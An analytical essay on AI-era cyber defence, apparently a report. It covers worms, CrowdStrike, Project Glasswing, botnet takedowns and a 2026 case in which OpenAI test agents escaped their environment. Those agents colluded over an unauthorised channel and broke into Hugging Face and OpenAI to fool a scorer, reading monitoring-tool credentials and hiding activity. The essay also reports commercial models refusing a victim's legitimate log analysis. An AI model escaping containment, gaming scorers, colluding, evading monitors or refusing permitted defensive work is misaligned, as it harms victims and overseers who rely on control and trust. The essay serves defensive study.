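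Imperfect diversity can still help a lot. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-defence program many times, using different models and programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed a screening on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Even so, when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

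Voting among three versions takes roughly three times as much compute. If defenders did all their work this way, a 9 to 1 advantage would shrink to 3 to 1, and at an exchange ratio of 5 they would lose unless the voting made their work much more effective. They would probably have to reserve voting for decisions that could do serious harm, such as changing the software that controls a power grid.

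Diversity may also mean using a weaker model. In general use, the weaker model may be only slightly worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on people's votes. A 25-point gap means people prefer the higher-ranked model only about 53 or 54% of the time. In security work the difference can be much larger, since few models could finish AISI's simulated attack on a company.

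Each additional supplier is also another possible insider. If each supplier's agents have a 5% chance of being hostile, a hospital that uses three suppliers instead of one raises its chance of letting in at least one hostile system from 5% to 14%. It can guard against a single hostile supplier by requiring agents from two suppliers to approve any risky action. The chance that at least two of the three are hostile is only 0.7% if the risks are independent, but it is still 5% if either all three are hostile or none are.

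## Surprise and the first move

A hostile system that already works inside a hospital or a power company can choose when to attack, and so can an outsider that has broken in and stayed hidden. An attacker that strikes first can do most of its damage before the defenders use their larger share of compute against it.

### What waiting buys

An attacker that finds an exploit can use it at once or store it. Using it risks losing it, because the victim may discover the flaw and the software's maker may then patch it for everyone. Suppose an attacker has 30 exploits, each of which opens 20 organisations, and responders can clean up 50 organisations a day. If the attacker uses one exploit a week, the responders deal with each wave in less than half a day. If it uses all 30 on the same night, 600 organisations need help at once, and the last of them waits 12 days. A compute majority would help if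 AI agents could do the responders' work. With ten times the capacity, the wait would fall to a little over a day, though a hospital whose systems are down may need help sooner.

Time inside a network can be even more useful than a stock of exploits. An intruder that goes unnoticed for months can learn which machines matter, find the backups and set up extra ways back in. Volt Typhoon had access to some American networks for at least five years.

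The intruder can also attack the defenders' own tools. Security software needs deep access to the machines it monitors, so an intruder that takes over the software, or the company that makes it, may be able to disable both the defenders' monitoring and their machines in one step.

The defenders also don't know at first who is attacking them. A gang that wants a ransom, a state preparing for war and a rogue AI looking for chips may all start by using a stolen password. A victim that guesses wrong may spend the first days protecting the wrong machines, or ask for help from people who can't provide it.

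### Growth against response

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer began to spread among machines running Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At the initial pace, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, and 75,000 is roughly the number of infected machines the researchers counted. In practice, growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks.

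*Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because Slammer had already reached almost every machine it could infect. The defenders had moved first, since Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it. Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the emergency call system in Bellevue, Washington.

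If an attack doubles every *d* minutes and defenders start to respond after *R* minutes, they face an attack 2^(*R*/*d*) times as large as it was at the start. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so an hour's delay made it about three times as large. Slammer, another worm, spread so fast that after an hour only the number of vulnerable machines limited the damage.

AI agents would probably spread more slowly than Slammer because they are much bigger. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet, while a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. In Palisade's longest test, the agent needed about 54 minutes for each new copy, which is closer to Code Red's pace.

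Even at that pace, hostile agents could soon grow too numerous for a majority of compute to defeat. Suppose the agents double every 54 minutes, the defenders have committed 15 times as much compute as the agents have, and the exchange ratio is 5. The defenders can win only until the agents have tripled, which takes about 85 minutes. This assumes that the agents don't run out of poorly protected servers with AI chips, though they might well do so. But it shows why a delay of a few hours can matter more than a large difference in starting compute.

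People can't respond within minutes at three in the morning, so defenders would have to let software cut off infected machines automatically. The software would have to decide in seconds whether blocking traffic would do more harm than the attack. Slammer was easy to block because it used a network port that few essential services needed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* warns that if the worm had used the port that carries web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

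### When many defenders share one product

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows machines protected by its software, and those that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected 8.5 million machines. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget reported that airlines stopped flights and that hospitals and government agencies lost services.

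This was an accident, but an attacker that controlled a widely used security product could do the same on purpose, or quietly make the product stop reporting intruders. The attacker wouldn't need a large share of the world's machines or chips. The accident affected under 1% of Windows machines but disrupted services worldwide, probably because so many organisations that provide essential services used the same product.

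The update got through because the program meant to check it had a bug. CrowdStrike already tested new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to install them late. But it sent these smaller updates to everyone at once, to respond quickly to new methods of attack. After the outage, the company promised to send them to a small group of machines first. If that group had contained 1% of the affected machines and the company had noticed the crashes in time, 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release also delays protection for everyone outside the first group, and a worm as fast as Slammer would finish spreading before the second stage began.

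Recovering from CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 took far longer than releasing it, even though nobody was working against the people making the repairs. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which AI agents took a defender by surprise. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had been communicating through an unauthorised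 channel. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they exchanged about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face first thought that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

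*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents spent the first two days mostly on preparation and exploration. On Saturday they carried out 7,677 actions, one every 11 seconds, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the agents did steal the credentials of a shared account. Somebody had mistakenly given that account administrator rights, so the theft opened several of the company's server clusters at once.

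AI helped to uncover the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that connections between the alerts revealed the break-in. The company's later technical report was more critical. According to noze's account, several security tools had raised alerts, but the company's systems neither combined them nor gave them enough priority during the attack.

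According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had been inside for roughly two and a half days. Much of that time was a weekend. The security team cut off the agents' network access on the Monday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. More compute for detection would have helped little if nobody was there to act on the result.

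By 16 July, three days after cutting the agents off, Hugging Face had closed the flaws they used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company eventually had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, though this figure is second-hand.

Working out what the agents had done was a separate job, which would have taken a person more than seven working weeks at one minute per action. Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which did in hours what it says would usually take days, and it published the full timeline on 27 July. The reconstruction depended on some of the attacking agents' own logs, which defenders can't count on finding. The company had retrieved them while fighting the intrusion, from an outside server that the attacking agents were using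 as a base.

The agents opened five datasets that appeared to contain test problems and solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets it hosts for others. But the agents had permission to alter some of its source code, so attackers with a different aim might have been able to reach the many developers who use its software.

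### Eleven days without a name

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was behind it or which model the agents were using. No human had ordered the attack, but the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that he believed the company had caught it before "the initiating humans" became involved.

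OpenAI didn't know the source of the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Identifying the source had taken 11 days from the first recorded action and a week from the last.

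After Hugging Face evicted the agents, they turned to OpenAI's own internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained administrator control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder that wanted to keep its access could have tried to use those credentials to stop the tool from detecting it. Hugging Face had protected itself, but nobody could protect the next victim by shutting the agents down until somebody identified their source.

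Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The risk is greatest before anyone knows the source. If the agents had shut down a power grid instead of reading datasets, a government might have had to decide within hours whether to retaliate, and could have learned 11 days later that it had blamed the wrong country.

### Models that refused to help

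When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, it first tried leading commercial models that run on their developers' servers. It had to show the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

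The commercial models run on a large part of the compute that, in the hopeful argument, belongs to the defenders. The models' developers meant the refusals to prevent harm, but the refusals also kept the victim from using those models for urgent work. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, were running with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full ability.

The weaker model was still good enough. This gives some support to Buterin's hope that defenders can manage with an AI slightly less capable than the attacker's, at least for reading logs. Understanding an attack afterwards is easier than finding the flaw that made it possible or stopping an attack in progress.

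David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Delangue argued that open models let defenders work without asking permission. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It said that the refusals were no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Removing the safeguards would also help attackers who use commercial models, such as GTG-1002, which had to deceive Claude to get its help. Developers could instead give vetted defenders a less restricted version, but a victim that applies for access during an attack may get it too late.

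### An unusual defender and unusual attackers

The case is somewhat encouraging because a company with a weaker model noticed an attack by hundreds of agents, evicted them and reconstructed what they had done. But few victims are as well equipped as Hugging Face, which had AI engineers and servers that could run one of the best open-weight models. A hospital that received the same advice would have to buy the servers and find someone who could use them.

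The agents also did less harm than they could have. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical report told Forlini that the agents ran all their destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations. They did hide some of their activity. They encrypted much of the data they sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, according to noze. But much of what they hid was meant to fool the test's scorer, and Mexico Business News reports that they often failed to cover their tracks. Attackers that wanted to destroy the company's data, or to stay in its systems for a year, would have been harder to defend against.

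They were also running on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could turn them off once it knew what they had done. It shut down the family of models by 23 July, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. No single company could do this to agents that had rented 10,000 chips under false names.

The surprise was partly avoidable. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating with one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI believed its repairs had solved the problem, but agents rebuilt their means of communication within days (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). The leaders who handled the outage hadn't understood the significance of what the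 agents were doing, although another team had seen some of it weeks before.

OpenAI had a tool that might have caught the attack, but didn't use it in the tests. The tool was the automatic review system from its commercial products. When OpenAI later ran it on a sample of the agents' records, it flagged many of their dangerous actions. With more compute, the company could have checked more records, but it first had to decide to check them and to stop the agents when it saw a problem.

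SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents' techniques were ordinary and only their autonomy was new. It advises readers to treat a developer's claims about how dangerous its own model is as marketing until others confirm them. Later, more detailed reports confirmed much of the story. They also support the point about technique, since the agents relied heavily on mistakes such as the misconfigured account. Defenders can find and fix such mistakes in advance, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to surprise them.

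### Why the first blow may fail

An attacker that waits for the right moment risks losing the exploits it has stored. Suppose it finds two new exploits a month. If others discover 5.7% of its flaws each year, the rate that Ablon and Bogart measured before AI could search for flaws, it will have about 100 working exploits after five years. If AI search lets defenders find and patch a fifth of its flaws every month, it will never have more than 10. A large compute majority would then weaken a surprise attack before it started, but only if people install the patches, since the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

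Hidden access can disappear in the same way. Suppose an attacker needs to keep ten footholds until the day of the attack, and defenders have a 5% chance each month of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that all ten survive is 60% after one month and only 5% after six. An attacker that uses the same method everywhere may lose them all at once, because defenders who find one foothold know what to look for.

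Using an exploit also reveals it. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that after the attack on Hugging Face, the maker of a program the agents had exploited released a version that fixed eight flaws whose discovery was credited to OpenAI's staff. Anyone else who had been saving those flaws for later could no longer use them against customers who installed the new version.

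An attack also reveals the attacker. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source because the stolen credentials in one company's investigation matched those in the other's. If an attacker fails to disable its opponents in the first strike, it faces defenders who are looking for it and know some of its methods. This is one reason the risk of even a partial failure could deter a system with a lot to lose.

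A strike meant to leave nobody able to respond has to succeed in many places at once. If an attacker must disable ten major defenders and has a 90% chance with each, its chance of disabling all ten is only 35%. The attacker can practise on its own copies of commercial software, but not on each defender's particular network setup. The defenders are much less protected if all ten use the same security product, because a single successful attack on the product's maker might disable them all, bringing the attacker's chance back up to 90%.

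Separation limits the damage when a strike succeeds. CrowdStrike's faulty update didn't affect machines that ran Mac or Linux systems, or those that were offline throughout the 78 minutes it was being distributed. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own failure and recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. A water utility can go further and keep its pump controls off the internet, though it then needs staff on site to run and update them.

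Offline backups protect against an attacker that destroys everything it can reach, but they work less well against one that waits inside the network before attacking. If a hospital keeps its backups for 90 days and the intruder arrived five months ago, every copy may contain the intruder's way back in. The hospital can still recover its patient records, but it has to rebuild its software from clean sources, and its doctors work on paper until then.

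## Whether defenders can act together

A hospital owns almost none of the world's AI compute. The defenders' majority can help it only if other organisations' work reaches its machines, usually as a patch. That requires many people to cooperate, most of them outside the hospital.

### From flaw to installed patch

In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. The model also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). wolfSSL's developers patched the library, but to protect the devices, companies whose products contain wolfSSL still had to add the new version to their software, test it and send it out, and owners had to install it.

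Before a patch exists, somebody also has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is (triage) and report it privately to the software's maintainers. Finders usually keep the flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is available.

More compute can speed up much of the work of finding and fixing software flaws, because agents can search code, reproduce crashes, draft patches and run tests. It does little for a maintainer who has to decide whether odd behaviour is intentional, or for a hospital that can restart a scanner only when no patient needs it. Suppose the whole process takes 100 days: 20 to find the flaw, 10 to confirm it, 10 to write the patch, 20 to test and release it, and 40 to install it. If compute makes finding the flaw and writing the patch ten times faster, the process still takes 73 days.

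### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Its partners search their own software, while Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes the open-source results on a dashboard, which showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
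| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | AI models |
| Reviewed by hand | 6,376 | Six outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms and Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be wrong.

People can't review possible software flaws as fast as AI models find them. On 8 October Anthropic had a list of more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Over the next 25 days the models found almost 9,000 more, while reviewers checked a few hundred.

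Maintainers have fallen behind too. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Since then, maintainers have received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At three patches a day, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken, some describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

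*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and says that attackers are known to have used only two of them. So few attacks isn't necessarily a failure, since defenders want to patch flaws before attackers use them. VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes, but that number comes from a separate public ledger that lists about a fifth of the findings.

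KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of the criticism but notes that outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. Those fixes may be the project's larger success. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Schneier (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 570 flaws in July and about 972 in September. He considers this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, and expects the numbers to rise until AI starts running out of flaws to find.

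Microsoft and Mozilla pay people to fix their code and can send updates straight to their users. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and every report gives them more unpaid work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to the company's May update, as quoted by longform.social.

In October Anthropic released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which shifts that work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By 6 November he had analysed 34, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. If each report took him two hours, he spent 68 hours on the analysis.

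### When one step falls behind

A mathematical model from October 2026, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, shows why defenders can't make up for one slow step by speeding up another. In the model, new flaws appear at an average rate *γ*, and defenders find each one at a rate *δ*, taking 1/*δ* on average. The flaws they find join a queue, and defenders patch them one at a time at a rate *μ*. Because new flaws keep joining, the average time from joining the queue to being patched is 1/(*μ* − *γ*), so *μ* − *γ* is the effective patching rate.

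Attackers look for the same flaws. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at a rate *λ*, and attackers exploit it and leave at a rate *θ*, so their number grows at the rate *κ* = *λ* − *θ*. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both of these conditions hold:

*κ* < *δ* and *κ* < *μ* − *γ*

The paper then doubles the capabilities of both sides:

| | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
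|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers, *κ* | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate, *δ* | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate, *μ* − *γ* | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit |

Effective patching is now six times as fast, but the number of attackers grows faster than defenders can find flaws. After 10 units of time, only one flaw in 148 is still undiscovered, but the group attacking such a flaw has grown about 245-fold. A few flaws that stay hidden for a long time therefore push the average up without limit. Patching even faster would not help, because defenders would have to find flaws more than 2.2 times as fast as in the baseline.

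This result depends on the example's assumption that attackers attract others twice as fast but move on at the same rate as before. If both rates doubled, the number of attackers would grow at 0.30 and defenders would keep up. The average also stays finite in a second version of the model, in which a flaw gradually attracts less interest.

Glasswing has the opposite problem, because finding flaws is fast and patching them is slow. In the paper's model, if flaws arrive faster than defenders can patch them, the backlog grows forever. The open-source backlog may eventually stop growing, since many of the flaws are old and AI models may run out of them, but for now using more compute to search only makes it longer. The paper proves that defenders with a fixed budget do best when their discovery rate equals their effective patching rate. Owners of AI chips can't easily match the two rates, because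 they can't convert chips into maintainers' time.

### A patch tells attackers where to look

The model doesn't account for the attacks that a patch can enable. Attackers can compare the new code with the old to work out what the developers fixed, then attack people who haven't installed the update.

GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20.40 exploit in much the same way, in the eight-hour session that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Kumari reports that a researcher had given it public information about a recently fixed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. One success in a test environment doesn't show how often such attempts work. But if attackers can repeat it, an organisation that installs patches after two weeks is exposed for all but the first eight hours of that time.

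Installing updates promptly isn't always enough either. Open-source developers often publish a code change before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI gave the larger GLM-5.3 a released version of Firefox and the public code changes made since then. The model built an exploit for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The exploits could have stolen files from anyone who visited a malicious page. Each took 12 to 48 hours to develop, and iXBT gives a cost of about $1,000. The same approach failed against Chrome even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

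Real attackers also use this gap. In August and September 2026, four espionage groups exploited flaws in Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome and Microsoft's Edge are built. Developers had fixed the flaws in the source code weeks before the fixes reached ordinary users, according to CyberExperts (2026). *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* cites another campaign, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The agents took under four hours to break into their first real target, and they broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

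### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone use "trailing-edge organizations" to mean those that run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Spending little on security could look sensible while skilled criminals had better targets, but it becomes much riskier as agents make attacks cheap.

In 2017, WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. If attackers can build an exploit in eight hours, slow organisations no longer have two months to install a patch.

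In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach.

An AI agent with access to Equifax's network could probably have found the forgotten application quickly. But years earlier an audit had recommended an accurate inventory of the company's machines, and Equifax had not acted on the advice. Outside defenders with plenty of compute could have offered to search the network, but the company would still have had to let them in and act on what they found.

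### Secrets and permissions

Defenders often have reasons not to tell one another what they know. The US National Security Agency knew for years about the Windows flaw that WannaCry later used, and it warned Microsoft only after hackers leaked the exploit. A company that reports an intrusion may help its competitors and invite lawsuits. But sharing can be very valuable. If an attacker uses the same method against 20 companies and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 88%. The companies that miss the attack benefit only if one that noticed it warns them.

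Secrecy also wastes compute. Some of Anthropic's findings are flaws that other people have already reported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed only two of these duplicates in September. By November it listed 1,654. The ledger includes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which lets Anthropic prove later what it knew. The fingerprint doesn't help other teams avoid the same work, because a different description of the same flaw produces a different fingerprint.

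Sharing more information is also risky. Schneier quotes a developer who found that a rough idea of a flaw was enough for his AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch was available. Open-source projects have traditionally told trusted partners about a flaw before announcing it publicly, so that the partners can prepare. If a leaked hint is enough for an attacker to find an exploit, each additional partner makes this practice more dangerous.

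The legal limits that Barten and Martin describe apply even to repairs, so a cloud company whose agents notice a flaw in a water utility's network can warn the utility but can't install the patch itself. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also requires authorisation for testing closed-source software.

These limits are reasonable because a patch that works everywhere else might stop the utility's pumps, and AI agents don't always stay within their instructions. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) cites an AISI report that agents acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. A utility can instead give a security company it trusts access before an attack, with agreed limits on what the company's agents may do.

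### Who gets the strongest models

Most defenders can't use the strongest models without the developers' approval. Anthropic first invited about 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. OpenAI said when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that it would use Daybreak to expand access and offer defenders looser safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. A small hospital outside these programmes may get the same kind of refusals that Hugging Face did.

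Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The chosen organisations also maintain software that many others use, so a hospital can benefit from their patches without using the model itself. Restriction gives defenders a head start, which they need because patching is slow. If everyone received the model on the same day, an attacker could immediately exploit the first flaw the model found, while defenders in the earlier example would need another 80 days to confirm the flaw and to write and install a patch.

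This advantage doesn't last long. AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, so defenders have roughly that long to act. That is enough time for a 100-day path, but not for a four-year backlog. Developers of open-weight models can extend it slightly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

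Once attackers can download a model comparable to an older, restricted one, keeping the restrictions mainly affects defenders who follow the rules. Restriction still makes sense for stronger models that have no open equivalent. Anthropic also has a programme that loosens restrictions on its other models for approved security professionals. This could help more defenders if small organisations can get approval before they need access.

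### Remedies that need no coalition

Automatic updates avoid many of these problems. Owners agree to them in advance, so a software maker can patch millions of machines without asking each organisation to act. In the 100-day example, cutting installation from 40 days to one would save more time than a tenfold speedup in both finding the flaw and writing the patch. But a faulty update also spreads quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, and hospitals may refuse automatic updates for machines that keep patients alive.

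Automatic updates also can't install a fix before the maker releases it. After the Firefox experiment, Epoch AI urged developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and advised against fixing several flaws at once if attackers could combine them. Updating Chrome also doesn't update the copies of its code inside other programs. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* found that the chat program Discord contained a version of Chrome nine major releases behind.

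Shared code can also be repaired without agreement among the organisations that use it, but someone has to do the repair and each organisation has to update its copy. Crosley advises companies to choose shared software that someone is paying to secure, and to contribute to the cost. A company could pay maintainers to review reports, which would address Glasswing's bottleneck more directly than another donation of tokens. Free tools also help, such as the AI system that came second in DARPA's 2025 contest, which is now open source, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025).

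Safer programming languages prevent some flaws. Programs in C can read or write outside the memory set aside for a task, or use memory they have already released. Languages such as Rust block most of these errors. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 Anthropic findings with published catalogue entries are memory errors, although that share may be inflated because memory errors often crash a program and are easy to confirm. The other third includes faulty login checks and encryption mistakes, which a safer language wouldn't necessarily prevent. Rust also lets programmers bypass its protections, and one of the memory errors on Anthropic's list is in a Rust file.

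Formal proofs can cover more, including the rule that a program must reject forged certificates, if the developers state that rule correctly. Murphy and Stone think formal verification may be realistic for some well-equipped companies, but that most organisations rely heavily on older software. AI could change this by rewriting old programs in safer languages and helping to prove them correct, which would be a good use of spare compute. Someone would still have to check that the new program does everything its users depended on, including things nobody wrote down. If a hospital's scanner runs software its maker no longer supports, the hospital may have to disconnect the scanner from the network or buy a new one.

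## Botnet takedowns as a precedent

When owners don't clean or patch their machines, others sometimes do it for them. Since the late 2000s, police forces, companies and volunteers have worked together against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. A takedown is a coordinated legal and technical operation to disable a botnet. The hopeful argument needs a large coalition to be able to drive a small hostile group off other people's machines, and takedowns are the closest historical case.

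### How a takedown works

Most botnets depend on control servers. The malware on each infected machine regularly contacts one of these servers for instructions, such as to send spam or install a program that locks the owner's files. If the malware can't reach a server, the machine stays infected but receives no new instructions.

Defenders can break this connection in several ways:

- Police or hosting companies can seize the control servers or switch them off.
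- Registries, the organisations that run domain names, can block the names that the malware calls. They can also point them at a "sinkhole", a harmless server that records which machines call it.
- A company that runs part of the internet's backbone can discard all traffic addressed to a control server, which engineers call null-routing.

All of these leave the malware in place. To remove it remotely, defenders need to know the botnet's commands and hold any encryption keys it uses. They can then order the malware to delete itself, or send the machine a program that removes the malware.

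Accessing a stranger's computer usually requires a court's permission. In the United States, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge approve a remote search of infected machines in five or more judicial districts. Authorities also arrest and sanction botnet operators, who can otherwise build a new botnet.

### Blocking 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows machines on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. By late December it was on at least a million computers. Each day, every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 new domain names and tried to contact each one. The worm's author could send new instructions by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block all 250.

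The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study based on interviews with 15 participants, describes how defenders registered the Conficker worm's domain names before the worm could use them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, so they knew each day's list in advance. At first some bought the names one by one. In late January 2009 Microsoft, the registries and several research groups began to coordinate. ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block names under .cn sooner than the group had expected. By 12 February the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

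The author soon released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national and general domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the operators of those domains to help. Meanwhile, through human error, it missed two names on the old list, on 10 and 17 March, which helped the author move nearly a million machines to the new version.

The longer list also made each unblocked name less useful to the botnet's operators, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. Through one unblocked name, they could reach about 1% of the machines that day, and they would need about 100 to reach 63%. Under the old system, they could reach every machine that was switched on through a single missed name. The group could therefore tolerate a few uncooperative registries, and some did refuse because they thought the blocking would break their national laws.

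The group blocked all the names on 1 April, the first day the new version used them. A week later the author got around the block, because the new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The author used this to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. Nobody has reported any later updates from the author. The blocking may explain this, or the publicity may have frightened the author off.

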